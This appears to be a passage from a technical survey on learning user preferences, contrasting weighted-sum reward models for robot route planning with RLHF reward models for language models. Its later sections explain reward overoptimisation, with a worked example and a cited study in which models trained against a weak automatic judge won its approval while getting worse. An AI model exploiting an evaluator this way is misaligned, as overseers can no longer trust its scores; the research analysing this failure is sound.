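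The comparison method in this study used random pairs of motions, and in some pairs the two motions were nearly identical. Well-chosen pairs might have narrowed the gap. The same ten people had just taken part in another experiment with language feedback, which Hirota and colleagues acknowledge could have biased the results.

Comments could address one complaint from the warehouse study, because someone who minds only one of the two rules a route breaks could say which one. But the system needs a lot of preparation before anyone can use it. For the spoon task, the researchers collected 321 motions and 496 sentences and matched them using three features they had chosen: the arm's speed, its distance from the pan and its success in picking up the spoon. Developers do this preparation, whereas in the warehouse users do it by drawing rules.

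The training also limits what users can talk about. The robot can process comments only about objects included in its training, and mostly about one feature at a time. It could not interpret a vaguer request, such as "be careful around the stove."

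## What a weighted sum leaves out, and how RLHF differs

Sliders and typed comments give users more ways to answer, but Wilde's robots still score behaviour with a weighted sum of features chosen beforehand. A user may care about something those features don't measure. Even when the features are complete, a weighted sum can rule out some sensible compromises.

### Preferences that no feature measures

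Because the cost function has no feature for the day of the week, the operator whose preferences change with the day "would appear erratic to the learner", as Wilde and colleagues put it.

Suppose an avoid zone fills with delivery staff on Fridays, and the operator's weight for it is 40 seconds on Fridays and 10 on other days. Every working day, the robot asks whether to take the direct route, which takes 60 seconds and crosses one edge of the zone, or an 80-second detour. The operator picks the detour on Friday and the direct route on the other four days. If the robot assumes that the operator answers correctly 90 per cent of the time, and initially treats weights above and below 20 seconds as equally likely, it ends the week assigning a probability of more than 99.8 per cent to a weight below 20, and so will drive through the zone every Friday.

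The robot treats the Friday answer as a mistake, although it was correct. A second feature that counted edges crossed on Fridays would fix this, but someone would have to think of adding it.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists missing attributes among eight common faults in reward functions. A reward function that leaves out an outcome gives no reward or penalty for it. Knox and colleagues note that good driving involves fuel use, wear on the vehicle and pollution, among many other things. The basic driving task in Wilde's simulations measures only heading, lane position, speed and distance to the other car.

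Optimising hard for the features a reward function includes can worsen the effects of leaving others out. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) describes a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that a system optimising only some of the things people value can end up in a state of arbitrarily low true value. The proof assumes, roughly, that each attribute has diminishing returns and that each further gain in one requires giving up more of another.

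### Compromises that a weighted sum cannot select

A robot has three routes past a work area. Each is scored on extra distance and closeness to people, and lower scores are better. Route A is the shortest but passes right beside people, so it scores (0, 10). Route C stays well away from them but is much longer, so it scores (10, 0). Route B is in between, at (6, 6).

Let w be the weight on distance and 1 − w the weight on closeness. The totals are 10(1 − w) for A, 6 for B and 10w for C. B beats A only if w is below 0.4, and it beats C only if w is above 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so a planner that uses a weighted sum will never choose B.

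This also causes trouble for learning. A user who likes B best will truthfully choose it over A and over C. If the learning method doesn't allow for errors, these two answers leave the feasible set empty. If it does, one of the two honest answers has to be treated as a mistake. Some of the contradictory answers in the warehouse study could have arisen this way, although they could equally have been slips.

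Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, replace the sum with a maximum. The cost of a trajectory T becomes

c(T) = maxᵢ wᵢfᵢ(T) + ρ Σᵢ fᵢ(T)

where fᵢ(T) is the trajectory's cost on objective i, and ρ is a very small number that breaks ties. With both weights at 0.5, A and C cost 5 and B costs 3, ignoring the tie-break. B stays the best choice as long as w is between 0.375 and 0.625.

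All three routes are Pareto-optimal, meaning no other route improves on one cost without being worse on the other. A known result in optimisation is that a weighted maximum can select every Pareto-optimal option, given the right weights. A weighted sum can do so in general only if every cost is a convex and continuous function of the trajectory. An obstacle that the robot can pass on either side breaks that condition.

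In simulations, Wilde and colleagues sampled 200 sets of weights for each method and counted the clearly different behaviours that resulted. The weighted maximum produced 17 ways around two obstacles, compared with 9 for the weighted sum. In the driving task, the counts were 29 and 22. On a map with 1,000 points, they were 40 and 11 when closeness to obstacles added up along the route, and 10 and 6 when only the closest approach counted.

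Minimizing the maximum weighted cost makes planning on maps harder. With a weighted sum, the planner needs to store only the lowest-cost route to each point, but with a maximum, that route may not be part of the best complete route. Suppose one partial route reaches a junction with weighted costs of (1, 5) and another with (4, 4). The second has the lower maximum. If the rest of the trip adds (5, 0), however, the first route ends at (6, 5) and the second at (9, 4), so the first is better. The planner must therefore keep every partial route that could still lead to the best complete one, and the number of these can grow exponentially. Wilde and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard.

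In practice, the planner keeps only a limited number of partial routes for each point. On a map with 2,000 points, keeping 50 gave routes within 0.1 per cent of the best cost. This took less than three seconds, about 250 times as long as an ordinary shortest-path search. Adding an estimate of the remaining distance cut the average time to under half a second. With that estimate, keeping only five partial routes was nearly as good and added almost no time. For continuous motions, using the maximum does not make planning fundamentally harder.

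Wilde and colleagues leave learning a user's weights for this cost function to future work, which may need a different model of how people choose. With equal weights, options with costs of (6, 6) and (6, 0) have the same maximum, so only the tiny tie-break separates them. A model in which people's accuracy depends on the difference in cost would predict that they choose almost at random, although the second option is obviously better.

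### What a small model makes possible

The weighted sum remains popular because it makes both planning and learning efficient. On a map, a standard algorithm finds the exact best route for any weights, and calculating maximum regret requires these routes. A small model also suits the limited data one person can provide. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 possibilities.

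Another advantage is that people can read the weights, though they may not be able to set them well. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to tune the eight weights of a simulated moon lander's reward function to match an expert's preferences. They adjusted the weights about 50 times on average, or 44 times if they saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices. Landers trained with the resulting reward functions touched down on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts when practitioners had not seen the score and 63 per cent when they had. The groups had only five and six people, but even specialists struggled to set eight weights, which is a good reason to learn weights from choices instead.

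*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) takes a middle position between a weighted sum and a large neural network. It keeps a short list of features but replaces the weights with a Gaussian process, which estimates the reward for any combination of feature values and how uncertain that estimate is. The method assumes that similar behaviours earn similar rewards. The learned reward can be higher for a medium speed than for a low or high one, which is impossible with a weighted sum of the same features. The robot chooses its questions by information gain.

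They tested this with ten people who taught a robot arm a version of mini-golf. Each person secretly assigned scores to eight targets, and the robot learned from their comparisons of shots that differed in speed and angle. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process correctly predicted 74 per cent of the answers people gave to new questions, compared with 62 per cent for a weighted sum. People rated its final shot 6.9 out of 9, compared with 3.4 for the weighted sum's.

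The task strongly favoured the Gaussian process, since a weighted sum of speed and angle is always highest for a shot at the edge of the robot's range. In simulations where the true reward was a weighted sum, the simpler model learned faster, though the Gaussian process eventually caught up. The Gaussian process method becomes slow with many features, and people still have to design those features, so it would not help with the operator's Fridays.

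Some recent robotics work also learns the features from data. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) describes learning preferences over such features. *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) fits both a weighted sum and a small neural network to people's choices, so there is no sharp boundary between robot preference learning and RLHF.

### The same kind of choice at a larger scale

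RLHF for language models also starts with a choice between two options, usually two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard model of these choices, in which the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference in reward between the two. Wilde and colleagues used the same formula for simulated users in the driving task. The two approaches differ in most of what happens before and after the choice.

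In the warehouse, one user answers questions about their own preferences, whereas RLHF uses many annotators' answers to shape a model for other people. PRISM, a data set that Liu and colleagues use as their main example, covers 21 language models and 1,500 participants in 75 countries. Each person in Wilde's experiments answers 10 to 20 questions, while even small RLHF experiments often use thousands of comparisons.

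To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that produces a single number. That layer computes a weighted sum:

r(x, y) = η · φ(x, y)

where x is the prompt, y is the response, φ is a list of features and η is a list of weights. The list has 768 entries for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for GPT-3. Training adjusts the features along with the weights, so the network can pick up on qualities that no designer thought of, including irrelevant ones such as length.

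A warehouse robot then looks up its best route, whereas a language model is trained with reinforcement learning, often using an algorithm called PPO. The language model repeatedly generates responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps it close to a reference model, usually the version from before this stage. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

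Maximum regret would be hard to use for a language model because it requires the best behaviour for each candidate reward, which would mean a separate, compute-intensive round of training for every candidate. This is an inference from how the two procedures work, not an experimental finding. A version that needs less compute could generate a batch of responses to one prompt and find the response each candidate reward model scores highest, but it would measure regret only among responses that the current model already produces.

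Researchers use other ways of selecting questions for RLHF, with mixed results. In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues used DPO to train four models of up to 7 billion parameters on responses the models generated during training. One method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then pairs of responses with a large estimated difference in reward. It brought almost no improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per round. Its clearest benefit was in training one small model to be harmless, where it avoided the severe damage to general abilities that random selection sometimes caused.

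Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found a much larger benefit. Their system matched or beat its baselines with as little as one sixth of the annotated data. Two of its methods favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, as did the method Oh and colleagues tested, so favouring such pairs cannot by itself explain the different results. One possible reason is that Oh's group compared active selection with random pairs from a model that kept changing, while Melikidze's group compared it with fixed baselines.

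Theory does not yet settle the matter. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) bounds the number of labels needed according to how hard the particular problem is, whereas earlier guarantees mostly covered the worst case. A language model developer therefore has less reason than a roboticist to assume that selecting questions carefully is worth the computing time.

### Accurate reward models and bad behaviour

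Wilde argues for judging a robot by what it does rather than by its weights, and a closely parallel argument applies to RLHF. A reward model can be accurate on average and still lead to bad behaviour, because training searches for high-scoring responses and may find ones the reward model overrates.

A simple example shows how this happens. Suppose a language model gives a response worth 5 in 999 cases out of 1,000, and a worthless one in the remaining case. The reward model scores the ordinary response correctly but gives the worthless one 11. Its average error is just 0.011. Under the penalty described above, the ideal result of training gives each response a probability proportional to

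π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/τ)

where π₀(y) is its probability before training, r(y) is its score and τ is the strength of the penalty. If τ is 1, the share of worthless responses rises from 0.1 to 29 per cent. If τ is 2, it rises to only 2 per cent, and if τ is 0.5, it exceeds 99 per cent.

The damage therefore depends on how strongly training optimizes the score, how much the reward model overrates the bad response, and whether the original model ever produces that response. Low average error guarantees little unless something limits the first two. Fluri et al. formally study this gap between reward error and regret.

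The problem can grow during training because the language model's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) addresses this by periodically retraining the reward model, with more weight on examples that resemble the language model's current responses. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a reward model by the true reward of the behaviour it produces rather than by its prediction error, much as Wilde uses path error.

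However, good behaviour from one system doesn't prove that the reward is sound. McKinney and colleagues learned a reward while training a simulated running robot, then froze it and used it to train a new robot from scratch. Training the first robot for longer between rounds of questions made it run better but made the new one run worse. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the comparisons came to cover mostly good running, so the reward guided an untrained robot poorly. Maximum regret may carry a similar risk, since it also concentrates on behaviours close to the best.

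Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, propose comparing the reward functions directly. Their method removes differences that cannot affect how the rewards rank behaviours, then rescales both rewards and measures the remaining distance. Without rescaling, two rewards could be almost equal and still rank all behaviours in opposite orders, for example if one is a tiny positive multiple of some reward and the other a tiny negative multiple. They prove that this distance gives both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The method requires the true reward, which researchers have in simulations but not for real users.

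### Regret as a theory of how people choose

"Regret" has another meaning in this literature. In Wilde's work, the robot uses regret to select questions, and researchers use it to judge what the robot has learned. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses regret in a theory of what people have in mind when they compare two short clips of behaviour.

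The usual theory assumes that people add up the rewards within each clip. Suppose two ten-second clips show a robot that starts 60 seconds from its goal and breaks no rules. In one clip it drives towards the goal and ends 50 seconds away, and in the other it drives the wrong way and ends 70 seconds away. Both clips get the same penalty for 10 seconds of driving, so the usual theory predicts no preference. The regret theory also includes the time still needed to reach the goal, which brings the total to 60 seconds for the first clip and 80 for the second. Since 60 is the best possible total, the second clip has a regret of 20.

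Knox and colleagues found that their theory predicted people's choices better in a simple grid world and led to better learned behaviour. The two theories agree on Wilde's warehouse questions because these show complete routes with the same start and goal. The choice of theory could matter for driving clips that end mid-journey.

### Problems outside the robot setting

In Wilde's experiments, the robot learns from one user at a time, which avoids the problem of users who disagree. If one person's weight for an avoid zone is 10 seconds and another's is 60, the average is 35. With that average, the robot takes the 80-second detour on the usual delivery, even though the first person would prefer the shorter route. Liu and colleagues warn that combining preferences into a single reward can favour majorities, and they leave open whether RLHF should aim for an average, a separate reward for each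 group or something else. Some methods give each annotator a reliability score, but someone with unusual values may then look unreliable, like the operator on Fridays.

The warehouse user is also harder to fool than an evaluator of language models, because the screen shows each route in full. Oh and colleagues found that training against a weak automatic judge could produce models that the judge preferred more than 90 per cent of the time, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by over 10 percentage points. An evaluator's approval can therefore rise while the model gets worse. The judge was itself a small model, so the result does not show that people would be fooled in the same way.

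Some behaviour is too complex for the evaluator to judge. Most people can compare two routes on a map, but few can compare two long proofs. Knox and colleagues assume in their regret theory that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, but acknowledge that this is less true when people lack expertise. For mathematics and programming, developers can often replace human judgement with automatic checks. Liu and colleagues note that these checks usually cover only a narrow kind of quality and do not directly measure whether a response is helpful or safe.
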